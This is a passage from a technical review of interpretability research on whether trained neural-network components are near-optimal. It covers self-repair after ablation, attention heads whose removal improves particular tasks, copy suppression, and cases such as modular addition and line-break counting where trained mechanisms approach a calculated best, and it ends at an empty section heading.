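Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads from models of different sizes and families and found that, for many late heads, the rest of the network restored some of the lost effect. This self-repair was incomplete on average, and no single percentage describes it, because the restored share varied greatly from token to token even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others the correct token's score ended up higher than before the removal.

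Much of this repair does not come from components that act as backups. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains becomes larger. The change in the right token's score from this source alone is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

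Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. When a head is removed, these neurons have less to cancel. Similarly, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name circuit to two heads that normally lower the correct name's score, and finds that the backup heads work differently.

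Unless a training method switches parts off at random, as some do, no head is missing during training, so a backup head never lowers the loss by replacing one. Training must therefore have selected the backup heads for something they do while the network is intact, perhaps on other kinds of text, so a head that looks redundant in one task may be useful in another.

Self-repair could still allow mediocre components to persist, if other parts of the network compensate for a head's mistakes as well as its absence. The ablation experiments do not test this directly, because removing a head is a much larger change than a training step.

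### Poor mechanisms or poor descriptions?

A small drop in performance after an ablation does not prove that a component contributes little, because self-repair may hide its contribution. A large drop can mislead too, as Saphra warned, because the ablation may leave the network in an unusual state. The ablation method can even affect whether removing a component appears to help or hurt. For example, replacing the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been helping. The head was in the last attention layer and only the final rescaling came after it, so the rescaling must have caused the rise.

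Replacing a component's output with its average usually disrupts the model less than setting it to zero. Gao and colleagues argue that the unrealistic internal states this creates should harm a circuit more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a bad explanation look good. They concede that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random other texts. Activation patching, which swaps outputs between prompts, has a different limitation. If two prompts share the same variable name, it cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

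More than one explanation of a network may pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found many different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations.

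Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two use different intermediate steps. To test whether certain neurons carry out a step, researchers set those neurons to the values they would have on another input, make the same change in the algorithm and check whether the outputs still agree. The two algorithms they tried both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

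XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell different explanations apart. Larger tasks have more inputs that could distinguish them, but larger networks also contain far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may be enough if they predict or control behaviour, even if they are not unique. That standard suits judging whether a mechanism works well, which depends on the inputs it gets wrong.

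The bracket circuit holds up best under this objection. Researchers used its description to predict two unusual kinds of failure, and both occurred in the complete model. Any rival description would have to explain the same failures, and so would also have to describe a mechanism that substitutes density for depth. The evidence is weaker for ordinary models. Their failure on long lists is consistent with averaging, but other mechanisms could fail there too. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also notes that the sparse models are much smaller than frontier models.

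For arithmetic, the objection undermines the claim that Llama has only a bag of unrelated rules, since the circles describe much of the same behaviour, but it does not affect the finding that the combined mechanism sometimes favours the right answer too weakly. The one-column lookahead also describes behaviour fairly well, because it predicts which sums will go wrong, and models did fail on sums chosen to test it. The evidence on backup heads does not show how good they are, because it concerns what they do after other heads have been removed.

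A component can look poor because its label is wrong, as with some attention heads that help models distinguish word senses. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found heads in two Pythia models that attend from such a word to the one that settles its meaning. Removing these heads from the smaller, 14-million-parameter model clearly made it worse at telling the senses apart. But the heads were sensitive to the position of the deciding word and to whether it was an adjective or a verb. One test of position inserted "kind of" before the noun to move the deciding word further away.

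These heads are poor general detectors of meaning. But they may do a narrower job well, such as attending to a nearby adjective. If so, the small model lacks a component for the harder task. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model handled such changes much better. The larger model's internal vectors explained 52% of the variation in people's ratings of word meanings, compared with 15% for the smaller model's. The smaller model was already close to 15% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, so the rest of its training did little to raise that figure.

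## Why can removing a trained component improve a model?

An attention head can harm one task while lowering the overall loss, so removing it can improve a model on that task. Researchers have found a number of heads whose removal helps, but they usually measure the improvement on one task at a time. Such results don't show that a head was harmful overall or that training should have removed it. Removing a component still seems a more direct test than judging a mechanism from a description, which works only if the description is right.

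### A search for harmful heads

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for small sets of heads whose removal makes a language model better at a given task, without any retraining. They used three open-weight models with about 3 billion parameters and either 576 or 672 heads each. For each model and task, the search had four steps:

1. Set one head's output to zero, measure accuracy on a discovery set of questions, restore the head, and repeat for every head in the model.
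2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most.
3. Try every set of one, two or three of those ten heads, which makes 175 sets, and pick the best.
4. Measure the effect of removing that set on separate test questions.

The last step matters because the best of 175 sets will score well on the discovery questions partly by luck. Each discovery set had 2,000 questions, except the one for programming, which had 374.

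The tasks were arithmetic, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and writing short programs (MBPP). Test accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by the following numbers of percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
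| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Number of test questions | 1,000 | 3,270 | 10,042 | 500 |

The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5% in arithmetic, which removed 44% of its errors. Most of the others are small enough that luck could be part of the explanation. If removing the heads fixes f answers and breaks b others out of n, the gain is (f − b)/n, and its standard error is roughly

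√(f + b) / n

SmolLM3's gain in programming is a net 8 problems out of 500. If the removal fixed 8 problems and broke none, the gain would be convincing. If it fixed 20 and broke 12, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Nguyen and colleagues give only the net result for the test questions, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

A cautious alternative is to treat the two versions of a model as if they had answered separate samples of questions, which normally overstates the error. Even then, eight of the 12 gains are more than two standard errors above zero. The other four are Qwen's gain in arithmetic and all three gains in programming. The smallest gain, 1.3 points on HellaSwag, is among the eight because that test has so many questions. All 12 results were also positive, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if the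 removals had no real effect and accuracy was equally likely to rise or fall. The models shared test questions, so the 12 results aren't fully independent, but the overall effect is probably real.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much the chosen heads and the gains depend on the discovery questions. Their search first tests each head alone, so it can also miss heads that do harm only in combination. They don't claim that every model has harmful heads for every task, and the experiment does not show what the removed heads were doing. Removing a head might even raise accuracy without improving any computation. For example, a model that answers "yes" too often would do better on BoolQ if losing a head pushed it towards "no".

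The results show each removal's effect only on the task that guided the search, so they don't show whether performance on other tasks got worse. Such harm is plausible, since a head can matter a great deal for one task and very little for others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for such heads, whose removal badly damages performance on one task but mostly leaves unrelated tasks unaffected. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing heads helped a multilingual model with one target language, or helped a model answer questions when the provided text conflicted with what it had learned in training. In both cases, the removed heads may have been useful for other tasks.

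### A harmful part in an optimal network

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that training can produce a harmful head even when nothing goes wrong during training. Their model has one layer with three attention heads and learns two tasks at once. Its inputs are built from three random signals, U, V and W, each equal to +1 or −1.

| Task | Inputs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | U, V, 0 | bV |
| B | U, 0, W | aU + cW |

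Here a, b and c are fixed positive numbers. Both tasks include U in the input, but task A needs the model to ignore it and task B needs the model to multiply it by a. The model's output works out to be a weighted sum of its three inputs, with weights w₀, w₁ and w₂. The average squared errors are therefore

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²
error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

and the loss is a quarter of their sum. Training can set w₁ and w₂ to exactly b and c, because only one task uses each of them. But both tasks share w₀. With a = 2, task A wants it to be 0 and task B wants it to be 2, and the compromise that minimizes the loss is 1.

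| | w₀ | Error on A | Error on B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After removing the head that carries U | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Removing the head makes the model perfect at task A, but it quadruples the error on task B and doubles the loss. The network is at its global optimum, so its components are jointly optimal, yet the head harms task A. A component can therefore harm performance on one task without being a failure of training.

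This result requires a single head to carry most of the weight on U. The loss doesn't require that, since three heads contributing a third each would do equally well. Gradient descent concentrates the weight because of how each head is built. A head's contribution to w₀ is

o · v · tanh(q · k)

where q, k, v and o are four of its own weights. When all four are tiny, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so a small head start matters a lot. If one head's four weights all start at 0.02 and another's all start at 0.01, the first needs only a quarter as long to take off. By the time the second would have taken off, the first has already removed most of the error, and there is too little training signal left for the second to catch up. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the competitors are heads learning the same signal.

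Each of the three signals ends up in one of the three heads, and all these assignments are equally likely if the random starting weights are small enough. In the clean case in the table, the head that carries U carries neither V nor W, which has a probability of (2/3)² = 4/9. By the same formulas, removing a head that carries both U and W also cuts the error on task A to zero, but does more damage to task B. A head whose removal helps task A therefore exists at least two-thirds of the time.

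Real training data don't weight every task equally. Suppose task A makes up 1% of the examples. The best compromise for w₀ is then 1.98, which leaves an error of about 3.92 on task A and almost none on task B. Removing the head would make the model perfect at task A but raise the average error over all examples from about 0.04 to 3.96. Benchmarks such as BoolQ resemble only a small share of what a language model learns from, so harmful heads of this kind should be easiest to find on the kinds of tasks researchers tend to test.

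The conflict exists only because the simplified model cannot distinguish the two tasks. The inputs contain enough information to do so, since W is present in task B and absent in task A. The formula aUW² + bV + cW gives the right answer in both tasks, but the architecture in the theorem cannot compute it because it cannot multiply inputs. A large language model can respond to context, so it may not need such a crude compromise. Nguyen and colleagues present the theorem as one possible mechanism and do not claim that this mechanism caused the gains in the real models.

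*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a transformer that sorts inputs into a positive and a negative class. Removing the six heads that contributed most to correct positive answers reduced the number of those answers by 257 and increased the number of correct negative answers by 50. The paper suggests that this reflects redundancy in the network. A simpler explanation is that the damaged model answered "positive" less often, which would make it right about a few more negatives.

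### Removing heads from code models

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to ordinary use in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They removed heads from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The models had to fill gaps in real Java files, such as a missing variable name, bracket or line ending. For each gap, the researchers recorded which tokens every head attended to and grouped similar patterns. They then trained a classifier to predict from these patterns alone whether the model's answer was right. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

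The researchers ranked heads by their influence on the classifier and switched off more and more of them. For each setting, they tested 1,000 gaps that the model had originally filled correctly and 1,000 that it had filled incorrectly. At line endings, removing a few heads from the 15-billion-parameter model produced up to 271 more correct answers, a gain of 13.6 percentage points on this sample. For text strings, the largest gain was 112 correct answers, in the 3-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed randomly chosen heads instead, accuracy gradually declined.

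The sample may exaggerate the benefit because half its answers were wrong, and the model is wrong less often in practice. A net gain of 271 could mean that the removal fixed 300 wrong answers and broke 29 right ones. In a model that is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would fix 60 and break 23 out of every 1,000 answers, a smaller but real gain. If the removal instead fixed 400 and broke 129, the same rates would fix 80 and break 103, making the model worse. The 271 is also the best result from many settings, and choosing the best result tends to overstate the gain.

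In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, performance collapsed after the researchers removed 100 to 400 of them, depending on the task and the method of ranking heads. Past that point, every answer that had been right became wrong, and no wrong answer became right. So although removing a few of these heads improved the model, it needed many of them.

Katzy and colleagues suspect that a model contains several circuits that can each produce the answer and that these compete for resources. Removing a few heads would let one circuit win, while removing many would destroy the last one that works. They say that this needs more research. Accuracy also rose when they removed a few of the heads whose patterns most strongly indicated a correct answer, which counts against the simpler explanation that removing heads helps because those heads cause mistakes.

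### Neurons that networks can do without

Removing a part from a trained network can't show whether the network would have been better off never developing it, because the other parts developed in its presence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) set out to avoid this limitation in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They studied class-selective units, which Saphra discussed as possible leftovers. These are neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class.

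They measured selectivity with the index

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is a unit's average response to its favourite class and r is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average selectivity to the loss, so that they could make training discourage or encourage it, and trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

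| Network and images | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Reduced to 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR10 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR10 | Reduced almost to zero | Fell by about 2 points |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting the researchers tried, and at a strong setting ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%. They also checked that the selectivity had not just shifted into combinations of units.

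Ordinary training therefore gave these networks more class-selective units than they needed, and in ResNet18 the excess lowered accuracy on new images. Gradient descent may still have done a good job of lowering the training loss, because discouraging selectivity improved test accuracy and may have done so by reducing overfitting. If so, the selective units helped the network classify the training images but made it worse on new ones. The experiments covered only older image classifiers, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that the result might not hold for other tasks. They mention a 2018 experiment in which removing selective units lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, often leaving overall accuracy about the same.

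### Heads that only looked harmful

Some heads in GPT-2 small seemed to make its predictions worse. When the model completes the earlier sentence about Ana and Tom, two late heads lower the score of "Ana", the right answer. Olsson and colleagues had also found heads that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, lower the score of the token an induction head would predict. Researchers call these negative heads, and anyone who judged them by either test would conclude that removing them would improve the model.

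*Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, examined one of the two heads from the name task, head 7 in layer 10, on a large sample of web text resembling GPT-2's training data. The head corrects a common mistake, which is predicting a word again because it has just occurred. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love". The head detects that prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it lowers the score of a second "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

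The head's weights are consistent with this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten the head suppresses most. When everything the head does except copy suppression was removed, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Removing the head's direct effect on the output raised the average loss by about 0.01, from roughly 3.03, so the head helps slightly on average across all kinds of text.

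A simple calculation shows how a useful head can look harmful. Suppose the earlier layers give a repeated token a probability of 90% in situations where it is right only 60% of the time, and there is one alternative. The average loss is

−0.6 log 0.9 − 0.4 log 0.1 ≈ 0.98

A head that lowers the repeated token's probability to 60% reduces the average loss to 0.67. But when the repeated token is right, the head raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51, so it would always look harmful in a test made up only of those cases. The name task is such a test, because the right answer is always a name that has already appeared. Even there, the negative heads do not suppress that name enough to change the model's answer.

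The same behaviour explains the results on random tokens, where the induction heads' predictions trigger the suppression. In several model families, heads that suppressed copying in one of the two tests tended to do so in the other. *Copy Suppression* warns that studying either test alone could wrongly suggest that a head uses details of that task. Earlier work made a similar mistake about heads that make the model more likely to give the true fact when a prompt contains a false statement, treating this as a preference for facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) notes that the same layer 10 head suppresses copying much more generally, and proposes that such heads would also suppress a true statement if the prompt contained one.

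If these heads correct copying, they should develop after the copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found this order in models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models tended to repeat the wrong name in sentences like the one about Ana and Tom. The heads that suppress the repeated name developed later, as the models recovered from this error. Here suppression favours the right answer, so the same kind of operation can help or hurt depending on which name it acts on.

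Correction may not explain every suppressing head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found suppressing heads in tiny networks that work in parallel with the copying heads. These suppressing heads don't receive the copying heads' output, so they can't be responding to a mistake in it, although they still seem to fine-tune the copying. McDougall and colleagues do not know why training forms suppressing heads, and they found weaker ones in larger models.

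### A stricter test

To show that a component really underperforms, its removal has to lower the loss over the whole training distribution. Setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero, which training could have done. If L(c, r) is the training loss, with c the head's weights and r all the others, a harmful head is one for which

L(0, r) < L(c, r)

If removing a head lowers the loss, the head is not optimal given the rest of the network, and the network is not at a global optimum. Weight decay strengthens this conclusion, since zero weights also carry no penalty. A head whose removal does not lower the loss may still be far from the best possible, because it has only been compared with having no head.

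The layer 10 head in GPT-2 small passes this test. Nobody has shown that the heads Nguyen and colleagues removed fail it, because accuracy on four benchmarks is weak evidence about the loss on all the training data. Their models had also been fine-tuned, with a different objective from the earlier and much longer phase of training. A head could have lowered the loss in the first phase and stopped being useful in the second, so it would need to be tested separately on the data from each phase.

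StarCoder2 is a better candidate. Its developers disclosed the training data, and filling gaps in code is close to what the models learned to do. Researchers could remove the same few heads and measure the average loss on a representative sample of that data, with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. If the loss fell, training would have kept heads that made the model worse.

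## When do trained components come close to the best possible?

Training comes closest to the best possible result on small, well-defined tasks that suit the network's architecture. For a few such tasks, researchers have calculated the best solution or prediction, and trained networks nearly match it. But "best" often means best for one architecture or under one penalty on the weights. How much we can learn about training from each result depends on whether the researchers fixed those conditions before or after they looked at the network. The evidence is weaker for large language models, because nobody can calculate their best weights.

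### Adding on a circle

The clearest case is modular addition, the task on which Varma and colleagues studied grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer does it by adding angles on circles, like the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. For sums modulo a prime number p, a circle of frequency k gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

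The five-parameter adder uses the same formula with p = 10 and k = 1. With only one frequency, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as the right answer. Averaging several frequencies widens the gap between their scores, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer. For p = 11, the scores are as follows.

| Frequencies averaged | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
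|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | −0.10 | 1.10 |

The smallest such lead over all questions is the network's margin. Larger weights increase every lead, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which weights give the largest margin in a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron adds

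(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the score of answer c. They proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's u, v and w are waves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Squaring helps because it multiplies the waves for a and b together, and the product of two waves contains a wave in a + b. It also contains a wave in a − b, which other neurons can cancel. Some networks without this structure also answer every question correctly, but their margins are smaller.

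The proof assumes that the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), that the training data include every possible question, and that training reaches the global minimum of a loss that includes a vanishingly small penalty on the weights. This penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the usual squares, so the network can spread the same output over many neurons without increasing the penalty. With ordinary weight decay, spreading the same penalty over more of these neurons would reduce their combined output, so the best network might not use every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only a few frequencies.

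The theorem describes the best network but does not prove that gradient descent finds it. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, however, networks trained with the unusual penalty approached the maximum margin, and almost all of each neuron's signal was at one frequency. Networks with ReLU units and an ordinary penalty came close to this pattern, with about 90% of a typical neuron's signal at one frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of how training reaches this pattern. In a similar network, the frequencies emerge one at a time, and the loss levels off near a saddle before each new one.

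Morwani and colleagues also calculated the best network for a version of parity that depends on only k of the input bits. Trained networks approached that optimum too, in a test with four relevant bits out of ten. Each unit raised its input to the fourth power, which multiplies four bits together almost automatically. The architecture therefore contained much of the solution before training, unlike that of the transformers that fail to learn parity.

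### Tracking a hidden state

When data come from a known random process, researchers can calculate the best possible prediction even when the outcome is uncertain. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to one of the other two states, with probability x each, or stays where it is. It then outputs one of three tokens. Each state has its own favoured token, which the process outputs with probability α, and the other two tokens split the remaining probability.

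An ideal observer keeps a probability b for each hidden state and updates all three whenever a token z appears:

new b_j = P(z | state j) × Σ_i b_i · P(i → j), divided by the total over all three states

Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so this has to happen one token at a time. An attention head instead handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up what they contribute. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed a constrained version, which adds a separate correction for each token:

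b = ⅓ + Σ (probability given that token alone − ⅓)

A token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step after the token appears. If x = 0.15, α = 0.6 and the same token keeps appearing, the two rules give the state that favours that token the following probabilities.

| Times the token has appeared in a row | Ideal | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
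| Very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The constrained rule gives repeated evidence too much weight. At α = 0.8, two identical tokens are enough to push its "probability" above 1.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on about 15 million tokens from this process. After the attention step, the internal vectors formed the pattern that the constrained rule predicts. After the small feedforward network that follows, they closely matched the ideal pattern, which *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found in trained transformers. Attention to earlier tokens also shrank by a factor of about 1 − 3x for each position further back, as the rule requires.

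The constrained rule fitted well for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually less well outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues show the match mainly by plotting the predicted and actual patterns side by side, so it has no overall score. The rule also gave the wrong sign for the input vectors at the first two positions, and the researchers could not explain why.

The attention step therefore performs Bayesian inference imperfectly, but the network as a whole performs it well because the feedforward step corrects the errors. This doesn't quite show that the attention step is as good as its structure allows, because nobody has proved that the constrained rule is the best an attention head can do. When α is high and the rule gives impossible probabilities, a trained head may well depart from it because something else works better.

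### Counting characters

Large models also contain mechanisms that look well engineered. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

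The model has to represent up to about 150 different counts. It places them along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for different counts. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and distant ones mostly do not. Giving each count its own direction would be wasteful, since it would use 150 dimensions. A straight line would use only one, but then either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the largest counts would need enormous vectors.

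The curve also ripples, so that some distant counts have slightly similar vectors again. Gurnee and colleagues show that the ripples result from packing many counts into few dimensions, rather than from a flaw. They started with an ideal arrangement in 150 dimensions, where each point resembles only its neighbours, and found that its best approximation in five dimensions had the same ripples.

To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count until it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset. A head then responds most when a certain number of characters remain. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

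The mechanism still has limits. A simple classifier that reads the count from the model's early layers is typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that divert the attention heads involved and disrupt the count. And the model seems to use only the length of the most likely next word. Suppose that "aluminum" has a 40% chance of coming next, "tungsten" 35% and "tin" 25%, and only "tin" fits. The chance of a line break should be 75%, the combined probability of the two words that don't fit. The researchers found no sign that the model adds up these probabilities. They say they did not establish how close its use of the line lengths comes to optimal.

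A similar curve in another model left a lot of room for improvement. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count on a helix. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict line breaks and another only to bring its internal vectors closer to a perfect helix, then measured how far each copy's line breaks were from the right place.

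| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Share of variation that a perfect helix explains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned on line breaks | 4.6 | 73% |
| Fine-tuned only on the helix | 7.3 | 93% |

The model with the neatest helix was not the most accurate. When the researchers copied a fine-tuned model's helix into the original model and changed nothing else, the error fell only to 12.9, so both kinds of fine-tuning must also have improved other parts of the computation. A neat representation is weak evidence that the whole mechanism works well, because the parts that build or use it may be much worse.

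The same was true of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9% and sharpened the model's circles for numbers, but copying the sharper circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%.

These gains don't prove that the original weights were poor for the original training loss. The largest errors were on long lines with few earlier lines to learn from, and the errors on the months questions occurred when the numbers were large. Todd and colleagues suggest that such cases are rare in the training data, in which case fixing them would have lowered the loss very little.

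### Memorise or generalise?

A different kind of argument for optimality looks at which strategy a network chooses and ignores its internal parts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of related tasks. In one, each sequence is a series of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network has to predict the next colour. It can use two strategies:

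- The memorising strategy stores the contents of all D urns and works out which of them the balls probably came from.
- The generalising strategy assumes that the urn could contain any mixture and estimates its contents from the balls drawn so far. With eight colours, if 5 of 12 balls were red, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 8) = 30%.

Each strategy is the best possible under its own assumption. The memorising strategy has the lower loss on the training urns, but it has to store more as D grows and does badly on new urns.

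Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The weight on memorising rises with

γ · N^(1−α) · (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity)

where N is the amount of training. The loss term measures how much better memorising predicts the training data, and it grows with training. The complexity term represents a preference for simple solutions. The researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power, β. This α has nothing to do with the one in the hidden-state process.

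Networks should therefore generalise at first and switch to memorising when the loss term overtakes the complexity term. The switch comes at

N = (difference in complexity / (γ × difference in loss))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the difference in complexity quadruples the time before the switch. With many urns, the two strategies also make nearly the same predictions, so the difference in loss shrinks and the switch may never happen.

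The formula has only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. The researchers fitted them using some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly for other combinations. In a version of the experiment based on linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two networks to switch deviated from the predicted times.

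This is strong evidence that training follows a regular trade-off. But a network that generalises has a higher training loss than one that memorises, so its strategy is optimal only for a learner that prefers simple solutions as well as low training loss. The formula also uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't describe individual components.

### Recovering a teacher

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* proves that a student recovers its teacher's components when the teacher averages the input over a fixed set of K positions and then applies a matrix to the result, as a simple convolutional layer for images does. The student is a one-layer transformer whose attention has to find the right positions while a second matrix learns to match the teacher's.

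After T steps, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by roughly a constant times

K · D⁴ / (η · T)

where D is the number of positions in the input and η is the learning rate. The proof includes a matching lower bound, so training really is this slow. Doubling the length of the input means sixteen times as many steps for the same accuracy. A second theorem shows that, after enough steps, the student also does almost as well as the teacher on very different kinds of input.

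The assumptions are strict. Attention must depend only on position, the training inputs must be purely random, and the data must be unlimited. In an experiment that used images of handwritten digits instead of random inputs, the student matched the teacher's outputs closely but did not learn the right attention for patches near the edge of the image. Those patches were almost always blank and provided almost no information, so the mistake had little effect on the loss.

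### What the successful cases share

The best-supported condition is that the network must have the capacity for a good solution. Piotrowski and colleagues tested this directly. When x is above ⅓, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights cannot be negative, and transformers with one head did worse. Adding a second head, whose contributions point the opposite way, fixed the problem. Ye and colleagues' experiments on graph connectivity also fit this condition, since the transformers learned a sound method when the training graphs were within their capacity.

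Long training also matters, because convergence in the teacher proof is slow. But it improves only what the loss measures. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, longer training lowered the loss but made the networks worse on new tasks.

A single dominant objective is less clearly necessary. Most of these networks learned only one kind of task, and Nguyen and colleagues proved that two conflicting tasks can leave a network with a head that harms one of them. But none of the experiments here varied the number of objectives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines well despite having learned much else.

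The role of clean data is also an inference, and clean data can still be noisy. The proof about teachers allows random errors in the answers, and the hidden-state process is random by design. But these datasets all seem to offer little reward for a method that fails elsewhere. The complete set of modular additions is an extreme example, because it leaves no new questions on which a shortcut could fail.

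Even together, these conditions do not guarantee near-optimal components. Mittal and colleagues' modular networks had one kind of task, unlimited fresh data and enough capacity for a perfect solution, but they still divided the work badly among their modules. There is probably also a selection effect, because researchers study tasks whose best solution they can calculate, and such tasks may be unusually easy for gradient descent.

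### Can any result count as optimal?

A researcher who chooses the constraints after seeing a mechanism can make almost any mechanism look optimal, a problem also raised in biology's debate over adaptationism. The studies differ in how well they avoid it.

Researchers can choose a standard of "best" that fits what networks are already known to do. The proof about teachers avoids this problem because its set-up specifies the best solution. Morwani and colleagues knew that networks add numbers by representing them as points on circles before they tried to explain it, and they used a penalty that made the proof work. But their theorem also gave an exact value for the maximum margin and required every frequency to appear, and trained networks could have failed to match either prediction.

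Piotrowski and colleagues' main constraint comes from the architecture, since attention adds separate contributions with no negative weights. But they adopted their constrained rule partly because it resembled the attention pattern they had already seen, so the match with that pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction that a second head is needed is better evidence, because it follows from the sign of 1 − 3x and the experiment could have contradicted it.

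Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their three numbers to the networks' behaviour, but they also tested the formula on conditions they had not used for fitting, which guards against overfitting. The evidence would be even more convincing if they could calculate the preference for simplicity from the architecture. They acknowledge that the compressed size of a program is only a rough guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement.

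Gurnee and colleagues' account is the most vulnerable to the objection. In one simulation, they let 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attract their neighbours and repel all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. They had set the range of attraction to match the error they measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had also found six dimensions. The simulation explains why a curve in six dimensions should ripple, but not why six would be the best number of dimensions for the model to use.

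### Do larger models come closer?

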